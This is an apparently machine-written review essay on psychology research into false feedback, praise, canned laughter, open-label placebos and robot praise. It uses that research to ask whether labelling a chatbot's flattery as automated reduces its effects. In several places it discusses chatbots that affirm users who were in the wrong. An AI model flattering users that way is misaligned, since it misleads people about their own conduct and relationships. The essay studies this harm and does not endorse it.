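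In the false-feedback experiments by Ross and colleagues, 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The researchers told each participant that she had done well or badly, and later admitted that the results were false. Participants understood and accepted this, but those who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher and expected better future results than those who had been told they did badly.

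A liking for praise can't explain this, since the effects of the false failure results persisted as well. Vanity can't explain it either, because observers with nothing at stake showed the same effect. In the second experiment, they watched the participants receive their results and then overheard the researchers' explanation, but kept a substantial part of their first impressions.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard suspected that people had been explaining the results to themselves. A student who hears that she is good at recognising real notes might remember that her friends confide in her. After the researcher withdraws the result, she still has that memory, and it still looks like evidence that she is perceptive. She doesn't notice that she thought of it only because of the false result. In the second experiment, the researchers gave some participants a fuller explanation that described the perseverance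 process itself, and this generally removed the false beliefs they had formed about themselves.

An affirming chatbot makes the problem worse because it also supplies the explanations, so the user who left her friend out of a trip doesn't have to search her memory for reasons why she was right. A better notice, modeled on the fuller explanation, would warn her that she may now have a one-sided set of reasons and that the chatbot selected them. But a line above a chat window might not work as well as a researcher explaining the point face to face.

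The students learned the truth after they had taken in the results, whereas a chatbot's banner is usually there from the start. In *The Transparency of Denial* (1985), Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff told people in advance that their feedback would be false. The feedback still influenced how people judged their own ability, so warning people early doesn't seem to solve the problem. This is more surprising than the original result, because these people never had a reason to believe what they heard. One explanation is that people have to take in a claim before they can reject it, and that taking it in is enough to start them thinking of reasons why it might be true.

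Both experiments may exaggerate the risk because they tested an unfamiliar skill. Few people know how good they are at spotting fake suicide notes, so the false result was almost the only information participants had. People know much more about familiar things, such as their own quarrels and writing, so false compliments about them may have less lasting effect.

### Enjoying praise without believing it

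People may also enjoy a compliment that contradicts what they think of themselves. According to the psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when they see themselves badly. Most people also like praise, so someone with a low opinion of herself has conflicting wishes.

Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, set up this conflict in the laboratory. They recruited about a hundred students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a scale of social self-esteem. Each student read a speech in front of a one-way mirror, believing that someone behind it was forming an impression from their appearance alone. The experimenter then brought in a handwritten evaluation that the researchers had prepared beforehand, describing the student as either socially self-confident or lacking in confidence.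 The students rated its accuracy and completed a checklist of their current mood.

| Average rating | After praise | After criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (5–45), students with a positive self-view | 32.5 | 10.5 |
| Accuracy (5–45), students with a negative self-view | 20.6 | 29.2 |
| Mood (0–89, higher is better), students with a positive self-view | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Mood (0–89, higher is better), students with a negative self-view | 59.9 | 52.0 |

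Students with a negative self-view thought the criticism was more accurate than the praise, but were in a better mood after the praise. To judge whether praise is true, people have to compare it with what they know about themselves. Swann and colleagues suggested that feeling pleased requires much less, because people only have to notice that the remark is favourable. If so, they can feel pleased before they have judged whether the praise is accurate.

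The experiment had no group without feedback, so some of the difference in mood may have come from criticism making people miserable. But the general pattern holds across many studies. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, combined 25 studies of emotional reactions and 38 of beliefs about feedback. They reported correlations, which are 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one perfectly predicts the other. Emotional reactions were more strongly related to how favourable the feedback was (0.29) than to how well it matched the person's self-view (0.13). Beliefs about the feedback were more strongly related to the match (0.30) than to favourability (0.18). Jussim, Yen and Aiello (1995), in *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback*, tested the same division with 172 people doing anagrams, and their results generally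 supported it.

The effects of praise on mood and belief aren't entirely separate, though. When Kwang and Swann looked only at how accurate people thought feedback was, perceived accuracy correlated almost equally with how favourable the feedback was (0.31) and how well it matched their self-view (0.33). People apparently find a remark more credible partly because it is nice. So praise can improve someone's mood without convincing them, but we shouldn't assume that it leaves their beliefs unchanged.

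Swann's research also supports the idea that the favourable reaction comes first. Ashokkumar and Swann (2020), in *The Saboteur Within*, describe experiments in which people chose between an evaluator who thought well of them and one who thought badly of them. When they had to choose quickly, people picked the favourable one whatever they thought of themselves. Given time, those with negative self-views switched to the unfavourable one. Having to rehearse a phone number while choosing had the same effect as hurrying. One participant, thinking aloud while choosing, said that the favourable evaluation "sounds good" but that the critic seemed to know more about her. The dual-attitudes account predicts the favourable reaction in the first few seconds, but people who had time to think acted on their considered judgement instead.

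Some physiological evidence doesn't fit the dual-attitudes account so well. In *Consistency over flattery*, Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues had students at Berkeley and Harvard give speeches to interviewers who praised or criticised them. Students reported a better mood after praise, regardless of self-esteem. But among those with low self-esteem, blood pressure rose slightly more after praise than after criticism, and at Harvard such students made more creative collages after criticism. Ayduk and colleagues point out that people may report the mood they think they ought to have, since success is supposed to make us happy. If blood pressure is a better guide to automatic reactions than reported mood, then the automatic reaction to praise isn't always favourable, which would be a problem for the account. But this evidence is weak, because the blood-pressure difference was only marginally significant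 and blood pressure reflects thinking as well as feeling.

The people in Swann's experiments also had a different reason for disbelief. They doubted the praise because it didn't fit their view of themselves, while a chatbot user who sees a warning doubts it because the source flatters everyone. If she thinks well of herself, heeding the warning means distrusting a compliment she would otherwise have found accurate, and nothing in her view of herself gives her a reason to doubt it.

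It is unclear how long the lift in mood lasts. In the speech experiment, half the students completed the mood checklist before rating the feedback's accuracy and half completed it afterwards. Praised students scored 14.7 points higher than criticised ones when the mood questions came first, but only 5.0 points higher when they came second. The feeling may have faded on its own within minutes, or thinking about whether the feedback was accurate may have weakened it. Students with positive self-views showed the same decline, so the cause wasn't just students with low self-esteem realising that the praise didn't fit them. The students' beliefs about the feedback did not fade in the same way.

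Chan and Sengupta found nearly the opposite, with the flattering store doing better after three days than at first. The results may be compatible, because a good mood can fade and leave behind a vague liking for whatever caused it. But for people with low self-esteem, the longer-term effect may be reversed. Ashokkumar and Swann review research in which married people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought highly of them. They might have feared that their spouse had misjudged them and would one day find out. It is unclear whether anyone feels that way about a chatbot, since users have less reason to fear disappointing it. A chatbot can also compliment the user again in its next reply, so a lift in mood that lasts only minutes may be enough to bring someone back.

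## Canned laughter as a test of the two views

If people react to approval before they ask where it came from, they should react even when it is obviously artificial. Recorded laughter is a convenient test because it implies that other people found a joke funny, but most viewers of an old sitcom know that an editor added it.

*Canned Emotions* (Baranowski, Teichmann and Hecht, 2017) traces canned laughter to Greek and Roman theatres, where some members of the audience took money to laugh in the right places. The best-known modern supplier was Charlie Douglass, a technical director in early American television. He reportedly stocked his "Laff Box" with laughs from a performance by the mime Marcel Marceau (Lieberman, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2009, *The Language of Laughter*).

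On the first view, an audience's laughter is evidence that a joke is funny because the audience could have stayed silent. Douglass's machine produced a laugh whenever someone pressed a key, so a viewer who knows this should find the joke exactly as funny as she would have without the laugh. On the second view, she should laugh along anyway, whatever she concludes about the joke. It is therefore important to separate laughing, which is closer to mood, from rating how funny the joke was, which is closer to belief.

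Viewers' knowledge is less reliable than it sounds, though. Buchanan-Dunne (2015), in *There's no such thing as canned laughter*, complains that people who object to canned laughter are often hearing a real studio audience. The makers of *Friends* recorded real laughter and then turned up the volume for some jokes. Most viewers therefore have only a general suspicion, like the shopper's suspicion of the saleswoman. A good experiment has to tell listeners where the laughter came from, and few have done so.

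### Laughing along and finding it funny

The early experiments tested only whether added laughter has any effect. Baranowski and colleagues describe Smyth and Fuller's 1972 experiment as the first academic study of the laugh track. It found that people who heard a recorded joke with dubbed laughter laughed more, laughed for longer and rated the joke as funnier. Fuller and Sheehy-Skeffington (1974), in *Effects of Group Laughter on Responses to Humourous Material*, repeated this with stronger and weaker material. With both, people showed amusement more often when laughter was dubbed on, and their ratings also rose. Martin and Gray (1996), in *The effects of audience laughter on men's and women's responses to humor*, played a radio comedy to 20 men and 20 women, one at a time, with or without the audience's laughter, and secretly filmed them. Lieberman and colleagues list this among the experiments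 in which recorded laughter increased both laughter and funniness ratings.

In Antony Chapman's 1973 experiment, by contrast, participants laughed more and longer when they heard canned laughter, but they did not rate the jokes as significantly funnier. Chapman suggested that people can distinguish their emotional reaction to a joke from their judgement of it. The second view predicts this pattern, but canned laughter is not strong evidence for that view, because most of the other experiments found that ratings rose along with laughter, and his experiment may have missed a small rise.

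The two outcomes are also hard to separate. When Baranowski and colleagues had an experimenter score how amused people looked, the scores correlated at 0.57 with how amused people said they were. The experimenter knew which clips came with laughter, so the true figure may be lower. Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues (2025) did separate the two outcomes in *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, which recorded the facial muscle activity of people listening to jokes. Those who tried to keep a straight face moved their faces less but did not reliably find the jokes less funny. Ratings fell reliably only when people tried to think differently about what they were hearing. In another experiment with 41 people, hearing someone else laugh raised the ratings and made it harder to keep a straight face.

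This is mildly encouraging for notices, which are also meant to make people think differently about what they hear. However, Mitschke's participants were reinterpreting the joke itself, while a notice would only tell people about the laughter.

Laughter may also matter more when the joke is weak. Nosanchuk and Lightstone (1974) played people funny anecdotes along with what sounded like other students' reactions over an intercom. Only the less funny anecdotes gained from the laughter. Fuller and Sheehy-Skeffington's results don't fully fit this pattern, because their stronger material gained as well. But people could plausibly rely more on others' reactions when they are unsure of their own, as someone who asks a chatbot about a draft often is.

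### Telling listeners where the laughter came from

Unlike those experiments, a 1998 study by Lawson, Downing and Cetola varied what listeners believed about the laughter, telling some that it was live and others that it was pre-recorded. According to Baranowski and colleagues, the laughter had less influence on people's judgements of the material when they were told it was pre-recorded. Lawson and colleagues argued that people treat only live laughter as an authentic judgement of the joke, and so as a reliable sign that it is funny.

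This is a clear case of discounting, and it favours the first view in one respect, because telling people that approval was manufactured weakened its effect on what they believed. The notice was closer to a non-contingency notice than to an identity label, since prerecorded laughter would presumably have followed the joke however bad it was. Baranowski and colleagues describe "less influence" but don't give the size of the reduction, so the laughter may still have had some effect. Their account also covers only people's judgements, whereas the second view expects the effect to survive in how much people laugh.

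Baranowski and colleagues' first experiment helps fill that gap, although they designed it for another purpose. They told 30 psychology students that some film clips would have additional sound and not to let it distract them. The students therefore knew that someone had added the laughter, and the abrupt cuts it sometimes caused would have reminded them. They still reported feeling more amused when they heard it (d = 0.46, about a medium effect).

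This result supports the second view less clearly once the clips are separated by type. The students watched comedies, frightening films and neutral scenes, and for the comedies the effect was practically zero (d below 0.01). As Baranowski and colleagues point out, laughter just after a ghost appears is funny because it is absurd. That has nothing to do with being swayed by other people's approval. The difference between the types of film wasn't statistically significant, so it may be partly due to chance. But people normally hear canned laughter in comedies, and the students seem to have ignored it there.

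In a second experiment, two actors posing as participants sat on either side of each real participant and laughed at the same moments.

| Outcome | Recorded laughter | Two people laughing in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement, all clips | d = 0.46 | d = 0.79 |
| Amusement, comedies only | d below 0.01 | d = 0.63 |
| Liked the clip and wanted to see the rest | No clear change | Rose |

The actors laughed less intensely than the soundtrack, so intensity can't explain why they had more effect. Participants believed the actors were other viewers reacting honestly, which is what matters on the first view. But participants were also sitting 60 cm from two laughing people, and may have felt awkward not joining in. The comparison is between two experiments with different participants, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight.

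The last row of the table is relevant to the worry that people will come to depend on chatbots because a brief lift in mood brings them back. In this experiment, recorded laughter left people somewhat more amused but didn't make them want to watch more.

Lieberman and colleagues tested laugh tracks in conditions closer to ordinary viewing. In 2005 Paramount mistakenly released a season of *The Andy Griffith Show*, a 1960s American sitcom, on DVD without its laugh track, and then issued a corrected version. The researchers therefore had two versions of each episode that differed only in the laugh track. They showed 114 students one of four episodes, with or without the laughter. On average, the laugh track made no significant difference to how funny the students found the episode (p = 0.99) or how much they enjoyed it (p = 0.62).

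Students in 2009 would presumably have recognised a 1960s laugh track as canned, so this result favours the first view, but it is weaker evidence than those p-values suggest. With about 57 people in each group, the 95% interval around a difference of zero runs from roughly −0.37 to 0.37 standard deviations, which is too wide to rule out a worthwhile effect in either direction. The students also watched in groups of two to five, so they could judge by each other's real reactions. Lieberman and colleagues recorded only ratings, so the results would look the same if the laugh track made students laugh more without changing their opinion of the episode.

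The opposite happened with "Black Day for Mayberry", the highest rated of the four episodes, which did worse with the laugh track than without it. Lieberman and colleagues attributed this to its more complex story and heavier satire. Perhaps viewers who were enjoying the episode without prompting resented the laugh track. Excessive praise for good work might irritate people in a similar way, but a single episode is weak evidence for that.

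### Whose laughter it is

Platow, Haslam and colleagues (2005), in *It's not funny if they're laughing*, played people a recording that was meant to be humorous, with or without laughter. They varied whether listeners believed the people laughing belonged to their own group, such as students at the same university, or to a different one. The laughter was artificial. According to Lieberman and colleagues, the experimenters recorded themselves laughing and dubbed the laughter twice to make the audience sound bigger.

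Listeners who thought the laughter came from their own group laughed and smiled more, laughed for longer and rated the material more favourably than those who heard no laughter or thought it came from outsiders. (Lieberman and colleagues count this among the studies that found no effect on ratings, but Platow and colleagues' own summary reports one.)

This result is hard to explain on the second view. If doubts about the source come only after the first reaction, people should have smiled at outsiders' laughter even if they then decided that it meant nothing. Instead, their belief about who was laughing seems to have affected the smile itself. This fits better with the argument from regard, on which approval matters when it comes from people whose opinion one cares about.

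But no one in the experiment learned that the laughter was fake. Participants who ignored the outsiders' laughter presumably thought the outsiders were sincerely amused but had a different sense of humour. That is a reason to discount someone's taste, and it would apply to a chatbot only if users saw it as a kind of outsider. Some may, though people who confide in a chatbot every evening probably don't.

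### Laughter that sounds forced

People can also recognize insincere laughter without being told. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this with 40 feeble jokes, such as "What's orange and sounds like a parrot? A carrot!" A professional comedian recorded the jokes, and the researchers added either spontaneous laughter or laughter produced on request. Neuroscience News' *Canned laughter works and makes ‘dad jokes’ funny* reports that both kinds raised the jokes' ratings, but spontaneous laughter raised them more. According to the science news site Scimex, the listeners were 48 neurotypical and 24 autistic adults, and the type of laughter made the same difference in both groups.

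Accounts of the size of the effect differ. Smithsonian Magazine puts the increase at about 10% for posed laughter and 15 to 20% for spontaneous laughter, while The Loh Down on Science's *Chuckle Tracks* gives 5% and 13%. For a joke that would otherwise score 3 out of 7, posed laughter would add between 0.15 and 0.3 points. Across the two accounts, posed laughter had roughly two-fifths to two-thirds of the effect of spontaneous laughter.

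If listeners noticed that the posed laughter was insincere, the result favours the second view, because insincere approval kept a good part of its influence, and on ratings rather than just on laughing. The comparison between the two kinds of laughter is sound, since the same people heard both. But the second view needs posed laughter to have helped at all, and Scimex mentions that the ratings without laughter came from a different group of people, so that claim depends on the two groups having had similar tastes.

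The other difficulty is that nobody told the listeners which laughs were posed. People do hear some difference. In *Impaired socio-emotional processing in a developmental music disorder*, 40 people heard laughs recorded in much the same way and rated their authenticity from 1 to 7. Posed laughs averaged 3.43 and spontaneous ones 4.85. But 3.43 is not far below the middle of the scale, so many listeners were probably unsure, and some of the posed laughter may have worked because listeners thought it was spontaneous.

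It is also uncertain whether insincerity explains why posed laughter had less effect. Sophie Scott, who led the research, says in Scientific American's *Real Laughs Motivate More Guffaws* that more intense laughter made the jokes funnier, and people who are helpless with laughter tend to be loud. A later brain-imaging study, *Mapping the differential impact of spontaneous and conversational laughter*, paired words with either spontaneous laughter or the politer laughter people use in conversation. The average funniness rating was 3.34 with spontaneous laughter and 3.27 with conversational laughter. The difference was statistically reliable in the main analysis, but too small for sincerity to have mattered much to these listeners.

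### How far a joke resembles a compliment

Canned laughter is about the joke, not the listener, who has no particular wish for the joke to be good. Someone who has just shown a chatbot her poem wants the praise to be true, and that wish might keep praise working where canned laughter fails. But disclosure could also weaken praise more than it weakens canned laughter, because laughter is contagious. In 1992, the psychologist Robert Provine found that recorded laughter made people laugh even when there was no joke. Nothing suggests that the words "great question" spread in this way, so praise may lack the reflex that gives a laugh track its best chance of working on people who know it is canned.

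A laugh track that raises ratings also hasn't necessarily misled anyone. If it makes someone enjoy a joke more, her higher rating may accurately report how funny the joke was for her. But the user who left a friend out of a trip can't make her decision right by feeling better about it. Funniness ratings are therefore only a rough stand-in for the beliefs that make flattery dangerous.

Praise is usually a stated verdict, and stated verdicts may influence people more than laughter does. In Baranowski and colleagues' third experiment, three actors rated each clip aloud before the participant did. When the actors gave low scores to comedies that earlier viewers had found very funny, participants' ratings differed from the earlier viewers' by 2.23 points on a scale from 0 to 8. When the actors' scores matched the earlier ones, the difference was 0.28. The experiment had only 20 participants, and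 because they answered in front of the actors, some may have given scores they didn't believe.

*Attenuated activation of the anterior rostral medial prefrontal cortex* describes the task in laughter research that comes closest to praise, in which a listener's laughter followed something the participant had done. People were more pleased when one listener laughed than when nobody did, and even more pleased when a group laughed. Researchers could test the two views much better with this task than with any sitcom, by first telling participants that the laughter was automatic and would follow whatever they did.

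## The case that openly automated encouragement can still help

In dozens of trials, people who knowingly took a placebo have, on average, reported feeling better than people who didn't take one. Until recently, it seemed obvious that a placebo could only help patients who didn't know they were taking one, and Schaefer, Liedtke and Enge (2025) recall in *Roles of administration route, expectation, and belief in placebos* that telling patients the truth would have seemed ridiculous.

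Encouragement might work in a similar way. A runner who knows that her app congratulates everyone who finishes a run may still start the next one a little more cheerfully. People who think flattery works even on those who see through it would predict the same effect, but they would see it as a weakness that others can exploit. The more hopeful view is that the effect benefits her and that nobody has fooled her to produce it.

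### What patients learn besides "this is inert"

Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, studied 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain and unpredictable bowels. Each patient met a doctor or nurse practitioner, who explained that the pills contained no medicine and then spent about fifteen minutes on four points:

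1. The placebo effect is powerful.
2. The body can respond to a pill automatically, as Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell.
3. A positive attitude helps but isn't necessary.
4. Taking the pills faithfully is critical.

Patients learned which group they were in only after this. Thirty-seven went home with a bottle labelled "placebo pills" and instructions to take two, twice a day. The other 43 got no pills but had the same number of visits and friendly attention. The table shows how the groups compared after three weeks.

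| Outcome | Open-label placebo | No pills |
|---|---|---|
| Overall change (1–7, where 4 is no change) | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Adequate relief over the past week | 59% | 35% |
| Fall in symptom severity (0–500 scale) | 92 | 46 |
| Gain in quality of life (0–100 scale) | 11.4 | 5.4 |

The first row shows the main outcome, where the difference was large (d = 0.79). The difference in quality of life could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The other estimates are also rough because there were so few patients. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in adequate relief runs from about 3 to 46 percentage points.

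The patients seem to have understood what they were taking. When the researchers asked what was in the pills, 16 of the 29 who answered wrote sugar, flour or calcium, and six wrote "nothing". Only one suspected a test medication.

In *Placebos without deception reduce self-report and neural measures of emotional distress*, Guevarra, Moser and colleagues (2020) used a saltwater nasal spray instead of pills. Students signed up for what they thought was a study of thinking, memory and emotion. Some read an article about placebo effects and were then told that the spray was a placebo that would calm their reactions to upsetting pictures if they believed it would. The rest, who didn't know the study involved placebos, read an article about pain and used the same spray, believing it would improve the physiological recordings.

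In the first experiment, 62 students rated how negative each picture made them feel. The placebo group reported much less distress than the others at the upsetting pictures (d = 1.00) and about the same at neutral ones. In the second experiment, researchers recorded the brain activity of 198 women as they looked at similar pictures. The late positive potential is an electrical response whose later stages reflect how people make sense of something emotional. It was smaller in the placebo group, starting about two seconds after each picture appeared.

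The published statistics imply an effect of about d = 0.43 on the brain response, less than half the effect on ratings. The spray also seemed to reduce the response to neutral pictures, so it may have dampened people's reactions generally, not just their distress. But politeness to the experimenter seems unlikely to explain this result.

### How much open-label placebos help

*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent summary, combining 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants. The average effect size was 0.35 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.44), which means a random person from the placebo group does better than a random person from the control group about 60% of the time. The effect was larger in patients (0.47) than in healthy people (0.29), perhaps because patients had more room to improve.

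The effect of open-label placebos also varied between trials. Fendel and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.87, so a particular open-label placebo may not work even though the average result is good.

The effect was 0.39 when people reported how they felt, but 0.09 on objective outcomes, meaning physiological measurements and behaviour, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.29. Only 17 comparisons used objective outcomes, so these trials may have missed a modest effect. Telling people they were getting a placebo probably didn't cause the gap, because Fendel and colleagues cite a similar one for deceptive placebos, which had an effect of 0.26 on patients' own reports and 0.13 on observers' ratings.

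A recent migraine trial shows the same gap. In *Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine*, Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found that three months of open-label placebos did not reduce the number of days patients had headaches. But patients who took them reported less disability from pain, a better quality of life and more overall improvement than patients who received only their usual treatment. They apparently coped better with their headaches, or at least felt that they did.

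The weak objective results may not be a serious problem if the encouragement is only meant to make people feel better, but they matter more if it is meant to change what people do.

Most of these trials also compare an open placebo with no placebo. They show that people can benefit from something they know is inert, but not how much more they would have benefited if they hadn't known. Kaptchuk and colleagues point out that 59% of their patients had adequate relief, while the usual placebo response in double-blind trials of irritable bowel drugs is 30–40%. They speculate that patients respond better when they are certain they are getting the treatment under study than when they have an even chance of getting a real drug. They may be right, but their patients differed from those in the double-blind trials and were told different things.

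### Politeness, volunteers and persuasion

Patients in an open-label placebo trial know whether they are getting pills, which can be hidden in a drug trial. Those who get pills may report an improvement because they think the researchers would like one, and those who don't may report feeling worse because they are disappointed. Kaptchuk and colleagues admit that they couldn't eliminate the bias from patients trying to please the researchers. Of the 38 untreated patients who answered a question about disappointment, 29 said they weren't disappointed.

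Guevarra and colleagues controlled for disappointment more convincingly, since their control group didn't know there was anything to be disappointed about. Across the seven comparisons with broadly similar control groups, Fendel and colleagues found an average effect of 0.50, compared with 0.29 when the control group got nothing. If disappointment were producing the results, the effect should have been larger when the control group got nothing.

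Politeness is harder to rule out. The brain recordings are some evidence against it, but the weak results on objective outcomes are what we would expect if many people were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Fendel and colleagues rated only two of the 60 trials as having a low risk of bias, even after relaxing the usual rules to allow for the lack of blinding.

Volunteers may also be unusually receptive. Kaptchuk and colleagues advertised for people interested in "a novel mind-body management study", which probably didn't appeal to sceptics. In *Acceptance of Open-Label Placebos Is Linked to Holistic Health Beliefs*, Seibel, Wabnegger and Schienle (2026) surveyed 326 people in Austria and found that those with holistic views of health were more willing to take an open-label placebo. Kaptchuk and colleagues reply that patients choose their treatments in ordinary medicine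 too, so a treatment that helps only those who want it could still be useful. That reasoning also applies to a running app that people choose to install, but less so to a notice that the law puts in front of everyone. The concern about receptive volunteers applies less to Guevarra and colleagues' students, who hadn't volunteered for a placebo study.

Most of the benefit may instead come from the explanation, and very little from the pill. Trials with a persuasive explanation had an average effect of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for those without one. But only eight comparisons lacked the explanation, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The editorial *Optimizing the therapeutic potential in clinical settings* describes a study of fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Patients' pain fell over time when their open-label placebos came with positive instructions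 and rose when the instructions were neutral.

The pill itself may even be unnecessary. Schienle and Kogler (2024), in *Reducing Emotional Distress with Open-Label Placebos*, had 183 people look at unpleasant pictures after taking a real placebo pill, taking an imaginary one or learning to think about the pictures differently. Mood ratings didn't differ between the three groups. But the experiment had no untreated group, so the ratings could also have matched because none of the methods worked.

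The explanation alone can't account for Kaptchuk and colleagues' results, though. Every patient heard the four points before learning which group they were in, and those who got no pills improved less. The patients who got pills also got a short reminder halfway through, but the pills may also have mattered because they gave people a way to act on what they had heard.

It is still unclear how the explanation helps. Guevarra and colleagues found no significant link between what people expected and how distressed they were, which is evidence against the natural assumption that the explanation works by raising expectations. Of the 26 studies they counted, 11 had asked about expectations, and only two of those had found a link. But people may be bad at reporting what they expect.

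### The placebo script and the flattery warning

If the explanation matters, the comparison with chatbots depends on what the notice tells users besides that the source is a machine. The table compares paraphrases of Kaptchuk and colleagues' script and the strongest warning that Ibrahim and colleagues put above an affirming chatbot.

| Placebo script | Flattery warning |
|---|---|
| This pill contains no medicine. | This chatbot is not human. |
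| Placebo effects are powerful. | It may agree with you when you are wrong. |
| Your body can respond automatically. | This could harm your relationships and well-being. |
| A positive attitude helps, but you don't need one. | No equivalent |
| Take the pills faithfully. | No equivalent |

The open-label placebo script and the flattery warning both begin by disclosing that the source lacks something people might have assumed it had. The script then gives patients reasons to expect a good response, while the warning gives users reasons to resist one. So we can infer little from the success of open-label placebos about how people will respond to praise with a flattery warning above it.

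A doctor can present the script's point about automatic responses as a reason for hope. The same point also worries people when it comes to flattery, so someone writing a warning would present it as a reason for caution.

A label saying that praise is automated matches only the first line of the script used in placebo trials. The most comparable trials are the few that left out a persuasive explanation, and their results are too uncertain to support a prediction. However, praise may depend less on an explanation than a sugar pill does, because most people like hearing that they have done well, while a sugar pill has no obvious appeal until someone explains why it might help.

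A real equivalent of the placebo script might be to tell the runner that the app congratulates everybody, that many people find this motivating anyway, and that she doesn't have to take it seriously for it to help. This would be honest only if many people do find it motivating. The placebo script has a similar problem. "Powerful" is a generous description of an average effect of 0.35, so patients who know exactly what is in the pill may still overestimate how well placebos work. Kaptchuk and colleagues themselves cite a review of 202 trials that found little evidence of clinically meaningful placebo effects in general, although the effects were larger in the 28 studies designed to investigate them.

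### A pill makes no claim

The comparison is also limited in a more basic way, because a pill doesn't assert anything. If the explanation was accurate, a patient can take it and feel better without forming any false beliefs. But a chatbot may wrongly tell a user that she was right to leave her friend out of a trip, and admitting that the verdict is automatic doesn't make it harmless if she believes it.

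For this reason, the placebo research is much stronger evidence that openly automated praise can improve people's mood than it is for any conclusion about their beliefs. Encouragement about the future is an intermediate case. "You can finish this run" is also a claim, but if hearing it makes the runner try harder, that effort may help make it true. "You did nothing wrong" can't become true in this way, because the trip is over.

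Even an effect on mood alone might do harm in a quarrel, by easing guilt. Sezer, Locher and Gaab (2022), in *Deceptive and open-label placebo effects in experimentally induced guilt*, made 109 healthy people feel guilty and gave them a deceptive placebo, an open-label placebo or nothing. People who got nothing felt guiltier than those who got a placebo (d = 0.53), and the open and deceptive placebos did not differ significantly. This is a rare direct test of whether disclosing a placebo weakens its effect. But with only 35 people in each placebo group, the experiment could have missed a reduction of nearly half a standard deviation.

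Relief from guilt is welcome if the guilt is excessive, but in other cases guilt gets people to apologise. A user who felt better after openly automated comfort might be less likely to ring her friend to apologise, even if she never believed that she was right.

### Confiding in a supposed chatbot

The placebo trials support the hopeful view only by analogy, but some experiments have tested people's responses to machines directly. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) asked people to chat online about either a concern and their feelings about it or their schedule for the day. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, but the partner was always a person, because chatbots at the time couldn't reply well enough. *Replika in the Metaverse*, an article mainly about a companion chatbot, gives the sample as 98 people.

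Ho reports in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that people who talked about their feelings came away in a better mood, more optimistic and feeling more understood than those who talked about their schedules. The benefit was the same whether they thought their partner was a person or a chatbot.

The experiment was too small to show that confiding in a supposed chatbot and confiding in a person had "the same" benefit. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the benefits could have differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in either direction without the difference being significant. The result is therefore compatible with Yin, Jia and Wakslak's later finding that an AI label made people feel less heard.

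The partner's contribution is also uncertain. Putting a worry into words may help regardless of who reads it. If so, the experiment shows that people can benefit from confiding in a supposed machine, not that its encouragement helped them. *Emotional support from AI chatbots* (2021) examined the support itself. Receiving emotional support made people see their partner as more supportive, which reduced their stress and worry, but support from a person strengthened that impression more than support from a chatbot did. This finding suggests that a machine's encouragement can help but may help less than a person's. It fits the experiments on labelled empathy better than Ho's result does.

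### Praise from robots

Shiomi, Okumura and colleagues (2020), in *Two is better than one*, measured the effect of praise on performance instead of feelings. They had 96 students in Japan type the sequence 4-1-3-2-4 as quickly and accurately as possible for 30 seconds at a time. After each of the twelve rounds, students heard a comment from a robot called Sota or an animated version of it on a screen. Some heard only neutral comments, such as how many rounds remained. Others heard praise from one robot, or the same amount of praise split between two. The next day, the researchers gave the students a surprise retest without praise.

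The table combines the results for the real and animated robots, using the averages that Shiomi and colleagues report for each group.

| Feedback on the first day | Score at end of first day | Score on second day | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral comments | 150.4 | 155.4 | 3% |
| Praise from one robot | 159.7 | 170.5 | 7% |
| Praise from two robots | 149.6 | 169.3 | 13% |

Both praised groups improved significantly more overnight than the group that heard neutral comments, and reported feeling happier. Whether the robot was real or animated made no significant difference.

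The claim in the title is less well supported. Students praised by two robots did no better on the second day than students praised by one. They improved more because they had finished the first day with lower scores. The comparison between praise from two robots and neutral comments is more reliable, because those groups had finished the first day with almost the same scores.

This is the best evidence that praise from an obvious machine can do more than improve someone's mood, and it concerns behaviour, where open-label placebos have shown the least benefit. The kind of feedback accounted for about 40% of the variation in improvement that the other factors left unexplained. That is a lot for a few compliments from a small robot and may be larger than the true effect, so the result needs repeating with more people.

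Like Mishra's participants, the students had no warning that the praise might be empty. Most of it did not depend on their performance, but two comments did respond to their typing. The researchers included these to keep students from becoming suspicious.

The experiment also didn't compare robots with people. Shiomi and colleagues based their design on *Social Rewards Enhance Offline Improvements in Motor Skill* (Sugawara, Tanaka and colleagues, 2012), which tested praise from a person on 48 people doing the same kind of task. Shiomi and colleagues say that robot praise worked similarly to human praise. That reasonably describes the pattern, but without a group that received human praise, they couldn't measure whether the robots' praise had a weaker effect.

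### When people expect AI to help

A flattery warning might spoil the benefits of encouragement by making people expect less from the chatbot. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tested how easily a discouraging description changes what people expect from AI. They told 64 people that an AI system would adjust the pace of a letter-recognition task to their stress levels, though no AI was involved. Half read that the system was reliable and had improved performance. The others read that it was unreliable and risky, and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed.

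People in both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on. They also did very slightly better when they believed it was on, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and answering 90.1% correctly instead of 89.4%. The discouraging description made no clear difference to either result.

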